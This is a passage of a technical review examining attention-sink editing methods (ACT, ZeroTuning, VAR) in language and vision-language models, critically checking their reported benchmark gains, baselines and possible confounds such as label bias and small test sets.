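Yu and colleagues ran MMLU on three other models. Accuracy rose by 0.42 points for Vicuna-7B, 1.09 for GPT-J-6B and 0.48 for OPT-2.7B. GPT-J-6B and OPT-2.7B started at 26.5% and 25.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so their gains are weak evidence about the effect of moving attention.

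### Results by model and prompt

The main experiments cover seven multiple-choice and seven text classification datasets. Yu and colleagues varied the number of solved examples in the prompt (shots) from zero to five. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

| Task and model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.72 | 1.50 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
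| Multiple choice, Llama-2-13B-chat | 2.61 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Multiple choice, Mistral-7B | 3.79 | – | – | – |
| Multiple choice, Llama-30B | 7.30 | – | – | – |
| Classification, Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.58 |
| Classification, Llama-2-13B-chat | 3.16 | 1.37 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| Classification, Mistral-7B | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Classification, Llama-30B | 5.12 | – | – | – |

The reported classification averages for two of the models don't match their scores on the individual datasets. A plain average over the seven datasets gives Llama-30B a gain of 4.13 points, not the reported 5.12. The same calculation gives Llama-2-7B-chat a gain of 1.47 points with no examples in the prompt and 0.24 with five.

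All the averages are positive, but they tend to shrink as more examples are added to the prompt. One explanation is that solved examples and ACT fix some of the same errors, such as answers in the wrong format. Another is that Yu and colleagues chose the heads using prompts without examples, so those heads may suit prompts with examples less well.

A single dataset can change these averages substantially. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B-chat gained 12 points on COPA, a test of choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. Without COPA, its average gain falls from 2.61 points to 1.05. The model also gained 6.48 points on Hellaswag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and its average change on the other five datasets was −0.04.

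The COPA test set also appears to be very small. Every COPA score for the Llama-2 models and Mistral is a whole percentage, as expected with 100 questions, so the 12-point gain is probably a net change of 12 answers. (The Llama-30B scores, 82.6% and 90.4%, fit a set of 500.) That may still be a real improvement, but COPA showed no gain with three or five examples in the prompt.

Classification has a similar problem. CB tests whether a hypothesis follows from a passage, and its scores are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests it has 56 questions. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B-chat answered two more CB questions correctly, which accounts for 0.51 of its 0.64-point average gain. With no examples, it gained 8.93 points on CB and 11 on TREC, which asks the model to sort questions into six categories. These two gains account for nearly all of its 3.16-point average gain. The smaller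 chat model rose from 11.8% to 18.8% on TREC, where guessing would score about 17%.

Yu and colleagues state that they chose heads using 1,000 held-out examples per dataset, and that this was less than a tenth of the validation data. That cannot be true of CB or COPA, whose validation sets have 56 and 100 questions. If they drew the examples for these datasets from the test questions, the gains there would be inflated.

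Llama-30B's gain is harder to dismiss, since it improved on all seven multiple-choice datasets, including by 13.3 points on Hellaswag and 12.0 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. But before ACT, it scored only 55.4% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, and its average was below that of the much smaller Llama-2-13B-chat. Llama-30B had not been tuned for conversation or instructions, so its answers to these prompts may have understated its ability. ACT could have helped by changing how it responded to the prompts.

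ACT also improved longer answers. On SQuAD v1, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, the share of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 31.6% to 41.8%. A score for word overlap with the reference rose from 47.9 to 64.3, so the improvement went beyond tidier formatting of answers that were already right. The 13B model gained 4.1 and 2.6 points on these measures. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of two-turn conversations out of ten, the two models gained 0.13 and 0.09 points.

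### The rerun on Llama-3.1

In 2025, Han and colleagues reran ACT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare it with their own method, ZeroTuning. They kept β at 0.4 and used prompts without examples.

| Dataset | Unmodified | With ACT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two labels) | 73.2 | 85.0 | +11.8 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five labels) | 45.4 | 43.8 | −1.6 |
| MR (film reviews) | 89.2 | 90.8 | +1.6 |
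| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 69.6 | 58.6 | −11.0 |
| CB | 82.1 | 82.1 | 0 |
| TREC | 14.0 | 15.8 | +1.8 |
| SUBJ (fact or opinion) | 44.6 | 44.6 | 0 |
| Published average | 59.59 | 60.11 | +0.52 |

The unmodified scores actually average 59.73, which reduces the gain to 0.37 points. Either way, the average gain includes two changes of 11 points or more that nearly cancel each other out.

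Average accuracy on the seven multiple-choice datasets rose from 58.84% to 59.15%. That gain came entirely from AQUA, a set of algebra problems, where ACT added 3.95 points, or about ten correct answers. Accuracy on the other six fell by an average of 0.3 points. Across all 14 datasets, accuracy rose on five, fell on four and did not change on five.

The SST-2 result again starts from a weak baseline. The unmodified model scored 73.2%, while the older and slightly smaller Llama-2-7B-chat had scored 92.8% in Yu and colleagues' test. Han and colleagues show that the unmodified model sometimes answered "neutral", which was not one of the two permitted labels. An edit that discouraged such answers would raise the score without improving the model's ability to recognise sentiment.

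The loss on BoolQ is more surprising, because the search for heads is supposed to exclude harmful edits. But ACT tests heads one at a time and then edits all the selected ones at once, and two edits that help separately may do harm together. ACT also chooses heads for a whole type of task, so a head that helps with sentiment could be kept even if it hurts BoolQ. Yu and colleagues saw a much smaller loss of 1.2 points on BoolQ with Llama-2-7B-chat.

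Han and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had no particular reason to get the best out of ACT. They also calibrated it on 500 examples, which may have been too few. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of examples per dataset, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 46.50% on MMLU with 300 examples, the same as without ACT, 46.56% with 600, and 46.82% with 1,000. The rerun may therefore understate what ACT would achieve on Llama-3.1 with full calibration, though using too few examples seems unlikely to explain why accuracy rose so much on SST-2 but fell on BoolQ.

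### Do later sinks waste attention?

Yu and colleagues suspect that later sinks divert attention from words with more meaning, and that ACT helps by returning it to those words. They tested this on MMLU with Llama-2-7B-chat by varying where the attention went.

| Edit | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.50% |
| ACT, freed attention shared in proportion | 46.82% |
| Freed attention shared equally among all tokens | 46.49% |
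| Freed attention to the question only | 46.10% |
| Freed attention to the answer options only | 45.24% |
| Reverse of ACT: attention moved from other tokens to the sinks | 46.21% |

The reverse edit, adding attention to the sinks, lowered accuracy by about as much as ACT raised it, which supports their view. The support is weaker if they made this edit on the heads ACT had chosen, since the search picked those heads because reducing their attention to sinks helped.

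The other rows fit the waste account badly. Sending the freed attention to the question or to the options made the model less accurate than no edit, though both should have helped if the problem were too little attention reaching meaningful words. Sharing it equally made no difference, and only the scheme that preserves the proportions among ordinary tokens raised accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the harm from changing the attention pattern too drastically, which is plausible, but it means that extra attention to meaningful words does not help in itself.

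The size of the cut also matters little. At β = 0.7, ACT frees half as much attention as at 0.4 but keeps nearly the full gain on MMLU, with accuracy at 46.77%. At β = 0.1, which removes almost all the attention to later sinks, accuracy was 46.65%. Setting the threshold for calling a token a sink at three, five or seven times the average changed the classification gain by no more than 0.05 points.

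Much of ACT's benefit may come from the search for heads. The search uses labelled examples to choose which heads to adjust, so it is a light form of training, even though the weights stay fixed. If cutting later sinks were useful in general, a rough choice of heads should capture some of the benefit, but ACT showed no benefit on MMLU when the search used 300 examples per dataset. Running the same search while taking attention from randomly chosen non-sink tokens would show how much of the gain depends on the sinks.

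## Why does scaling attention to the first token help in opposite directions on different tasks?

Scaling attention to the first token changes how strongly attention heads write to the residual stream, and the best strength seems to differ between tasks. But much of the gain on classification tasks probably comes from correcting the form of the model's answers or a bias towards one label, which could also explain part of why some tasks benefit from more attention to the first token and others from less. The main evidence comes from ZeroTuning, Han and colleagues' method, which adjusts the one sink that ACT leaves unchanged.

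### How ZeroTuning works

ZeroTuning multiplies the first token's attention weight by a factor g. The sink gets more attention when g is above one and less when it is below one. The supervised version uses 500 labelled examples for calibration and has four steps.

1. Profile the heads. Raise the first token's attention in one head at a time and measure accuracy. A head is "up-effective" if accuracy rises and "down-effective" otherwise.
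2. Keep the larger of the two groups. Han and colleagues normally edit the top 40% of the heads they identify.
3. Try different values of g on the chosen heads together, and keep the value that gives the highest accuracy.
4. On each new input, scale the first token's attention in those heads by g and renormalise.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the search takes four to five minutes on a single GPU.

The profiling is coarse. A head counts as down-effective if raising its first-token attention makes no difference, even if lowering it would make no difference either. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, but Han and colleagues' plots show only 32 heads, numbered 0 to 31, so each test seems to have changed the heads with the same number in every layer. These heads have no particular connection with one another, so an up-effective set may include heads that would do better with less first-token attention.

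Han and colleagues also tried scaling both groups, each with its own factor, but this did no better than scaling one group alone. As with ACT, the combined effect of changing several heads is not simply the sum of the effects measured one head at a time.

The unsupervised version needs no labels because it chooses the heads and g by minimising the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads out. The search can use other texts of the same kind or the test questions themselves as inputs.

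When fast attention code doesn't expose the attention weights, ZeroTuning scales the first token's key or the queries instead. Scaling the key leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, although the size of the effect depends on the first token's logit. Scaling a query multiplies every logit at that position, which changes those proportions. Han and colleagues ran Qwen-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B with fast attention code, so the edits to these two models were slightly different from the edit to Llama.

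### Gains on three models

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven classification and seven multiple-choice datasets, using prompts without solved examples.

| Model | Classification, unmodified | Classification, ZeroTuning | Multiple choice, unmodified | Multiple choice, ZeroTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.59 | 71.44 | 58.84 | 61.48 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.10 | 68.19 | 63.10 | 64.84 |
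| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 67.67 | 71.87 | 60.05 | 62.20 |

Measured from the corrected baseline of 59.73, Llama gained 11.71 points on classification, against less than one point with ACT on the same datasets.

The multiple-choice gains are much smaller, and individual datasets account for much of them. More than half of DeepSeek's gain comes from LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where its score rose from 27.8% to 35.6%. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 7.804 to 7.966. Nearly all of that gain came from the second turn, where the score rose by 0.28 points, compared with 0.03 in the first.

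### Testing other positions and layers

Han and colleagues tested whether the first token is special by scaling the attention to one position at a time in all heads and layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried the first, second, third, middle and last tokens on SST-2 (film review sentiment), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and LogiQA. Scaling attention to the first token gave the largest and most stable gains on all three. Increasing it improved results on SST-2, while reducing it improved results on BoolQ and LogiQA.

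The comparison between positions is uneven because scaling by the same factor has a much larger effect on a strong sink. Doubling the weight of a first token that receives 0.8 of the attention has the same effect as multiplying the weight of a token that receives 0.01 by 81. The test therefore shows that the first token is the easiest place to make a large change. A better control would leave the attention alone and multiply the outputs of the same heads directly.

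Han and colleagues next scaled attention to the first token separately in layers 1 to 10, 11 to 21, and 22 to 31. Accuracy followed a similar trend in each group, though scaling either of the first two groups usually had more effect than scaling the last. Scaling all the layers together usually worked best. They suggest that the earlier layers have more effect because they build representations and integrate knowledge. A simpler explanation is that a change in an early layer passes through more of the model.

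This test could not have found a group of layers where scaling helped in the opposite direction to the whole model, because Han and colleagues tried only factors up to one for BoolQ and LogiQA, and only factors from one to two for SST-2 and three other datasets.

### How consistent are the two directions?

Han and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method on Llama, which separate the effect of the factor from the effect of choosing heads. The first two edited columns below show results with a fixed factor applied to every head. The next shows results with the best factor found by search, still applied to every head, and the last shows the full method.

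| Dataset | Unmodified | All heads, g = 0.6 | All heads, g = 2 | All heads, best g | Chosen heads, best g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.2 | 53.8 | 86.2 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MR (film reviews) | 89.2 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| BoolQ | 69.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 82.4 |
| TREC (six question types) | 14.0 | 17.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 | 26.2 |
| SUBJ (fact or opinion) | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45.2 | 66.6 |
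| Classification average | 59.7 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| LogiQA | 39.4 | 40.2 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 25.7 | 22.5 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| MathQA (algebra) | 33.6 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.6 |
| Multiple-choice average | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.5 | 61.5 |

The averages cover all 14 datasets, including those left out of the table.

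The direction matters a great deal on SST-2, where accuracy differs by 32 points between the two fixed factors. On BoolQ they differ by only two points, and both are slightly better than no edit. BoolQ's large gain appears only when the method also chooses heads. (This is hard to reconcile with the plots for the position and layer tests, whose BoolQ scales run to 80% and 78% even though those tests chose no heads.)

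Han and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because the tasks require different things. In their view, judging sentiment requires weighing a whole sentence, so flattening the attention over its words helps by keeping the model from focusing too much on one negative phrase. They think sharpening the attention helps on BoolQ because answering its questions requires finding a few facts in a long passage.

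The algebra datasets don't fit this account well. A word problem depends on a few exact numbers, so sharper attention should help, yet both datasets did better with more attention on the first token. The differences are small, only four to eight questions in each direction.

The BoolQ results are also hard to explain by attention being spread too thinly over a long text. If that were the problem, ZeroTuning should help more as the prompt gets longer, but its gain stayed between 12.6 and 13.8 points when Han and colleagues inserted up to 300 irrelevant tokens. Adding one solved example, which also lengthens the prompt, cut the gain from 12.8 points to 2.0.

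### Does less attention to the sink sharpen the rest?

Scaling attention to the first token doesn't sharpen a head's attention in the usual sense, because the ratios between the other tokens' weights stay the same. Suppose the first token has 0.80 of the attention and two other tokens have 0.15 and 0.05. Multiplying the first token's weight by g = 0.5 and renormalizing raises the other two weights to 0.25 and 0.083. The difference between them grows from 0.10 to 0.17, which is what Han and colleagues mean by sharpening, but the ratio is still three to one. Doubling all the logits would sharpen the head's attention in the usual sense, by changing that ratio to nine to one.

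A head's output is av + (1 − a)m, where a is the sink's attention weight, v is its value vector, and m is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Scaling attention to the sink changes a but not m, so if v is close to zero, it changes only the length of the output vector. In effect, ZeroTuning manually turns up or down the volume control that Fu and colleagues describe.

A head with a larger output could still sharpen attention in later layers. Those layers compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, which includes the head's output, so they might concentrate more on the relevant words. To show this, one would have to measure the ratios between ordinary tokens' attention weights in later layers before and after the edit.

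The sink's value vector isn't exactly zero either. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that it is typically a third to a tenth as long as other value vectors in the same head and points slightly away from them. A short vector can still affect the output noticeably when its attention weight is large. If the sink gets 0.8 of the attention and its value is a fifth of the usual length, it contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the output. The other tokens together contribute at most 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and less if their values point in different directions. In such a head, scaling attention to the sink changes the output's direction as well as its length.

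Han and colleagues prove that scaling has a larger effect when the first token starts with more attention. Their proof holds the difference between two other tokens' weights fixed, but that difference can't stay fixed as the first token's share approaches 100%, because the total left for the other tokens shrinks toward zero. The next table instead keeps the other tokens' proportions fixed and shows their total attention.

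| First token's weight | Others, no edit | Others, g = 0.6 | Others, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

Doubling the first token's attention weight has its largest absolute effect when that weight is about 0.41. A head that gives almost all its attention to the sink writes very little before or after the edit. ZeroTuning's results therefore probably depend mostly on heads that divide their attention between the sink and the text, and they offer little evidence about heads that are almost idle.

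### Correcting format and label bias

Some of the baseline scores are too low to measure how well the model understands the text. In SUBJ, the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective, so guessing should score about 50%, but Qwen-2-7B scored 13.0%. Either most of its answers were outside the two permitted labels, or it swapped the labels. ZeroTuning raised the score to 54.4%, still close to chance. This one dataset accounts for 5.9 points of Qwen's 13.1-point average gain on classification.

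Llama's results on SUBJ suggest a different problem. It scored 44.6% unmodified, with ACT and with g = 0.6, and 44.8% with g = 2. The simplest explanation is that the model gave nearly every sentence the same label. Editing chosen heads raised accuracy to 66.6%.

SST-2 and MR both involve labelling short pieces of film reviews as positive or negative. Llama scored 73.2% on SST-2 and 89.2% on MR, a 16-point gap that is unlikely to come from its ability to classify sentiment. The prompts were almost the same, but the SST-2 prompt called the text a user's message and the MR prompt called it a movie review. With ZeroTuning, Llama scored 91.6% on SST-2 and 92.0% on MR.

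Irrelevant text had an even larger effect on SST-2. With 300 extra tokens, the unmodified model fell to 32.0%, while the tuned model still scored 85.4%. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to disrupted mixing of information. But guessing between the two labels should score about 50%, so many of the unmodified model's answers were probably neither label.

Han and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They found that on SST-2, where scaling up first-token attention helps, ZeroTuning reduced the number of invalid "neutral" answers. When they scaled it down instead, the model often answered uncertain examples with "neutral" or "The" rather than a permitted label. They describe the improvement as the model refocusing on its instructions. But scaling up the first token lowers attention to the instructions by the same proportion as to everything else, so any better focus on them would have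 to arise indirectly.

ACT also improved the SST-2 score, though it wasn't designed to add attention to the first token. Auto-PASTA, which has the model pick out key words in the prompt and then increases attention to them, raised accuracy to 89.6%. If the model's trouble were too much attention to a few striking words, Auto-PASTA should have lowered accuracy. All three gains are easier to explain if each edit happened to discourage invalid or biased answers. Not every edit does this, since scaling all heads by 0.6 lowered the score to 53.8%.

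The effect of solved examples in the prompt also supports this reading. An example shows the model what form of answer to give, and it should leave less for ZeroTuning to do if the problem is one of form. Han and colleagues kept the heads and factor from the prompts without examples, and measured these gains over the unmodified model:

| Dataset | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
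| BoolQ | 12.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five labels) | 6.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AQUA | 4.7 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The gains on the two classification tasks mostly disappear once the prompt includes one example. The gain on MMLU is small but steady, so format is unlikely to explain all of it. The largest gain on AQUA came with two examples, but it amounts to only 18 questions.

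Label bias is harder to judge on BoolQ. In both full BoolQ outputs that Han and colleagues print, ZeroTuning changes the answer from "False" to "True", as one would expect if the unmodified model answered "False" too often. But two chosen examples are weak evidence. One tuned output also contradicts itself, starting with "True", then giving "False" and repeating its justification. A marking scheme that checks only the first word would count it as correct.

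A direct test would compare ZeroTuning with a correction that can't change how the model processes the text. One such correction would restrict predictions to the permitted labels and add a constant to each label's logit, using the same 500 examples to choose the constants. Any gain from ZeroTuning beyond that of this correction would be better evidence of improved understanding.

### Entropy, temperature and confident errors

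The unsupervised version performs almost as well as the supervised one.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.2 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| SST-5 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| BoolQ | 69.6 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| LogiQA | 39.4 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| Average | 59.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |

As g increases, average entropy falls and then rises again. It is lowest near the value of g that gives the highest accuracy, so g can be chosen without labels by minimizing entropy. This also makes the results more credible, because the search can't fit g to the answers to the calibration questions.

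Low entropy does not reliably indicate a correct answer on an individual question. For uncertain examples, the model could become more confident in an invalid answer as g fell, or in a wrong label as g rose, before it switched to the right one. Han and colleagues argue that these effects largely cancel out across a dataset, so entropy still tracks accuracy at that level.

The method may work on SST-2 by moving probability onto the permitted labels, which would lower entropy and raise accuracy without the model understanding the reviews any better. The entropy values are roughly 1.4 to 1.6, but two equally likely labels have an entropy of only 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-two logarithms, so the model must have been spreading probability over other tokens. Some of these may have been harmless variants, such as a capitalised label, or words in an explanation after the answer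 if the average included them.

ZeroTuning and temperature, a setting that divides all the final logits by the same number, both change how certain the predictions are, but only ZeroTuning can change the order of the tokens. Han and colleagues point out that temperature can't change which token has the highest logit, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer at any temperature. The gains therefore can't come from a change of confidence alone, but a correction for label bias could still explain them, because it can change the order too.

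On SST-2, ZeroTuning corrected more than 80% of errors where the model's confidence in its answer was below 0.5, but almost none of its confident errors. Han and colleagues conclude that the method brings out knowledge the model already has instead of replacing false beliefs. The exception was confident answers of "neutral", which more attention to the first token could still change to a permitted label.

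ZeroTuning corrected errors best in the group where no answer had a probability of at least 0.5. In a two-label task, this means some probability lies outside the two labels, so answer format could also be a problem in that group. Close decisions are easy to reverse, so the errors the edit corrected have to be weighed against the correct answers it spoiled. On SST-2, the net effect was an 18.4-point rise in accuracy.

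Very low and very high scaling factors both harm the model's output. As g approached zero, the model tended to loop, repeating a single answer such as "True" without its usual explanation. When g was very high, it gave incomplete answers or stopped following complex instructions. The looping is related to, but milder than, the collapse that follows when the first-token sink is removed entirely.

### What the labelled examples contribute

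Much of the classification gain comes from choosing which heads to scale. Scaling all heads by a single factor, selected with labelled data, raised Llama's average by 4.86 points, and choosing heads as well added another 6.85. Two thirds of that additional gain came from SUBJ and BoolQ, where uniform scaling had little effect. On multiple-choice questions, uniform scaling alone gave 1.65 of the 2.64 points gained.

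The search has few settings to adjust, but it could still inflate the results if it used the test questions. Most scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test questions, the same number as in the calibration set. However, the BoolQ results are some evidence that the two sets were different. The searched factor for all heads scored 71.2% there, below the 72.0% from a fixed factor of 0.6. If the search had used the test questions and tried 0.6, it would not have chosen a factor that scored lower.

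To compare ZeroTuning with ordinary training, Han and colleagues gave 500 labelled BoolQ examples to both ZeroTuning and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the model's weight matrices. They kept the LoRA training light, with rank-4 additions and three passes through the data.

| Method | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.6% |
| LoRA | 81.2% |
| ZeroTuning | 82.4% |
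| LoRA and ZeroTuning | 83.6% |

ZeroTuning beats LoRA by only 1.2 points, or about six questions, and stronger fine-tuning might well reverse that. Han and colleagues acknowledge that more data or longer training could teach a model to adjust its first-token attention similarly.

The unmodified model scored 80.4% on BoolQ with one solved example in the prompt and 83.4% with two, so two examples did about as well as LoRA and ZeroTuning combined did with 500. All three approaches probably worked mostly by correcting how the model answered, since two examples are unlikely to have taught it much about reading passages.

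### Is attention to the first token wasted?

These results show no sign that attention on the first token is generally wasted, since reducing it lowered Llama's average on both kinds of task. Scaling it by 0.6 in every head lowered the average by 3.0 points on classification and 0.8 on multiple choice. Doubling it raised the classification average by 2.5 points and lowered the multiple-choice average by 0.3.

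*Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) found that learned scaling more consistently reduced attention to the first token. Its fine-tuning method, Enlightenment, learned factors for this attention in five layers of Qwen3.5, and all five were below one, ranging from 0.51 to 0.86. In the one layer where the paper plots the effect on separate groups of heads, the reduction fell mainly on two of the 16 groups. This pattern fits excess first-token attention in particular heads better than an excess throughout the model. As with ZeroTuning, the factors depend on the tasks used for training.

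The opposite directions are easier to explain if attention to the first token regulates output strength, which can be too high for one task and too low for another. They also fit Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account, in which a model needs some mixing but too much is harmful. This is limited support for either explanation, because a setting that corrects answers to one prompt may not be closer to what the heads do in ordinary text. If one solved example in the prompt can remove most of the benefit, the best value of g depends on both the task and the prompt.

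## Do vision-language models answer better when attention is moved off visual sinks?

One method slightly raised scores in several vision-language models by moving attention from sinks to the rest of the image, but it took attention from text sinks as well as visual ones. A later study moved attention off visual sinks alone, in newer models, and accuracy stayed about the same.

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns image patches into vectors, a small connecting network adapts them, and the language model processes them as extra tokens alongside the system prompt and the user's question. An image often takes up hundreds or thousands of tokens. Each head's attention weights sum to one across image and text tokens, so attention to the language model's own sinks or to visual sinks leaves less for ordinary image tokens.

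### How Visual Attention Redistribution works

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that some image tokens draw high attention from every word. For example, the same few patches draw high attention when the model processes "knife" or "cup", though they show neither object. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), moves attention from these sinks to the other image tokens in four steps.

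1. Find the sinks. For each token, take the hidden-state entries where the underlying language model has its massive activations. Divide their values by the root mean square of the whole vector, ignore the signs and keep the largest. A token is a sink if the result is at least 20.
2. Choose the heads. For each text token, discard heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention. Of the rest, keep those in which non-sink tokens receive at least a fraction ρ of the image attention.
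3. In the chosen heads, cut the attention to every sink by 60%, whether the sink is in the text or the image.
4. Share out the freed attention among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

VAR edits the attention of every text token, including generated ones, in every layer except the last. The fraction ρ is 0.8 for general benchmarks, 0.9 for benchmarks on visual detail, and 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks, which test whether a model describes things that aren't in the image.

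In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink entries are 1415 and 2533 of 4,096. A score of 20 means one of them accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. The start marker's massive activations occur at the same entries, so Kang and colleagues think visual sinks arise through the same mechanism as text sinks.

They also found that most visual sinks lie in the background, but so do most image tokens. On one set of labelled images, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

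### Does the model use its visual sinks?

Before building VAR, Kang and colleagues masked the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B so that no text token could attend to them. They measured the effect on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Masking the sinks made little difference, while masking the same number of random image tokens significantly reduced performance. Despite their high attention weights, the visual sinks also added less to the text tokens' hidden states than ordinary image tokens did.

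The random tokens are an imperfect control because Kang and colleagues drew a new set at every layer, whereas the visual sinks appear early and persist to the last layer. They acknowledge this, and also that masking may push the model outside its normal range. POPE tests only whether objects are present, so it could miss any information the sinks carry about the scene as a whole.

### How much VAR improves answers

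The table gives VAR's results on six models. The first column of results is the average gain on nine general benchmarks scored out of 100. The next column is the share of image captions that mention at least one object not in the image, so lower is better. MMVP tests whether a model can tell apart pairs of images that a common image encoder represents similarly.

| Model | General benchmarks, gain in points | Captions with an invented object, % | POPE accuracy, % | MMVP, % |
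|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.6 | 45.0 → 43.2 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.4 | 20.6 → 17.3 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 24.7 → 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 0.8 | 42.9 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.9 | 36.0 → 39.1 |
| VILA-13B | 1.2 | 31.0 → 29.7 | 83.6 → 85.4 | 23.1 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.7 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 1.0 | 32.4 → 31.8 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

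The gains are small but consistent. VAR improved every model on all ten general benchmarks, including MME, which isn't scored out of 100. The largest gains were usually on VizWiz, a visual question-answering set, where LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. Kang and colleagues chose the settings on a random tenth of a few benchmarks and then tested on all the questions, so some test questions had also been used for tuning. That overlap can hardly explain the gains on benchmarks they had not used for tuning.

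MMVP has 150 image pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 5 correct pairs to 14, or about 9%, which is still well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The caption results have another weakness. A model can invent fewer objects simply by mentioning fewer objects, and Kang and colleagues don't report how many of the real objects the captions covered.

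The MMHal-Bench results reported for VAR are inconsistent with the benchmark's usual grading. GPT-4 grades the answers to 96 questions, normally from 0 to 6, and gives at most 2 to an answer that contains a hallucination. With VAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score rose from 2.36 to 4.26, while its share of hallucinated answers fell only from 51.0% to 45.1%. If 45.1% of the answers scored at most 2, the average could not exceed 4.20 even if all the others scored 6. Either one of these figures is wrong or the grading differed from the usual scheme.

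Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted copy, helped LLaVA-1.5-7B more than VAR did. It raised accuracy on GQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 62.0% to 66.2%, while VAR raised it to 63.5%. Using both gave 67.1%, so VAR added 0.9 points on top of contrastive decoding, compared with 1.5 points alone.

### What the ablations show

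Kang and colleagues tested other versions of VAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet, in the last column, grades open-ended answers about images.

| Edit | POPE accuracy | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 31.1 |
| VAR | 85.9 | 33.7 |
| Freed attention to image and text tokens | 85.3 | 33.5 |
| Freed attention to text tokens only | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| VAR in all heads | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Where the freed attention goes matters, since moving it to text alone lowered the POPE score by 15 points. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model attends too little to the image. However, splitting the attention between image and text kept nearly all the gain on MM-Vet, so giving all of it to the image added little on that benchmark.

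In the last version, the model could no longer produce usable answers, probably because the formula causes heads that normally write very little to write image content strongly. For example, if a head gives 0.98 of its attention to a text sink and 0.01 to non-sink image tokens, VAR would take 0.588 from the sink and raise the image tokens' share to about 0.60.

None of these versions separates the two sources of the freed attention, visual sinks and text sinks. This is a serious gap because VAR chooses heads that already give little attention to visual sinks. With ρ at 0.8, visual sinks hold at most a fifth of a chosen head's image attention, so moving 60% of that to the other image tokens would raise their attention by at most 15%. The limit is 7% with ρ at 0.9 and 60% with ρ at 0.5. Any larger increase must come from text sinks.

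### Removing visual sinks from newer models

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. Their main test was V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, with a box marking the object in question. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lies outside the box and receives at least 100 times the average share of the image attention.

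In seven of the ten models, these sinks received between 24% and 81% of the image attention at the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, they received at most 12%. The language model seems to determine which group a model belongs to. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and visual sinks received 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. Most of the same tokens remained sinks when a generic prompt replaced the question, so which tokens become sinks depends little on the question.

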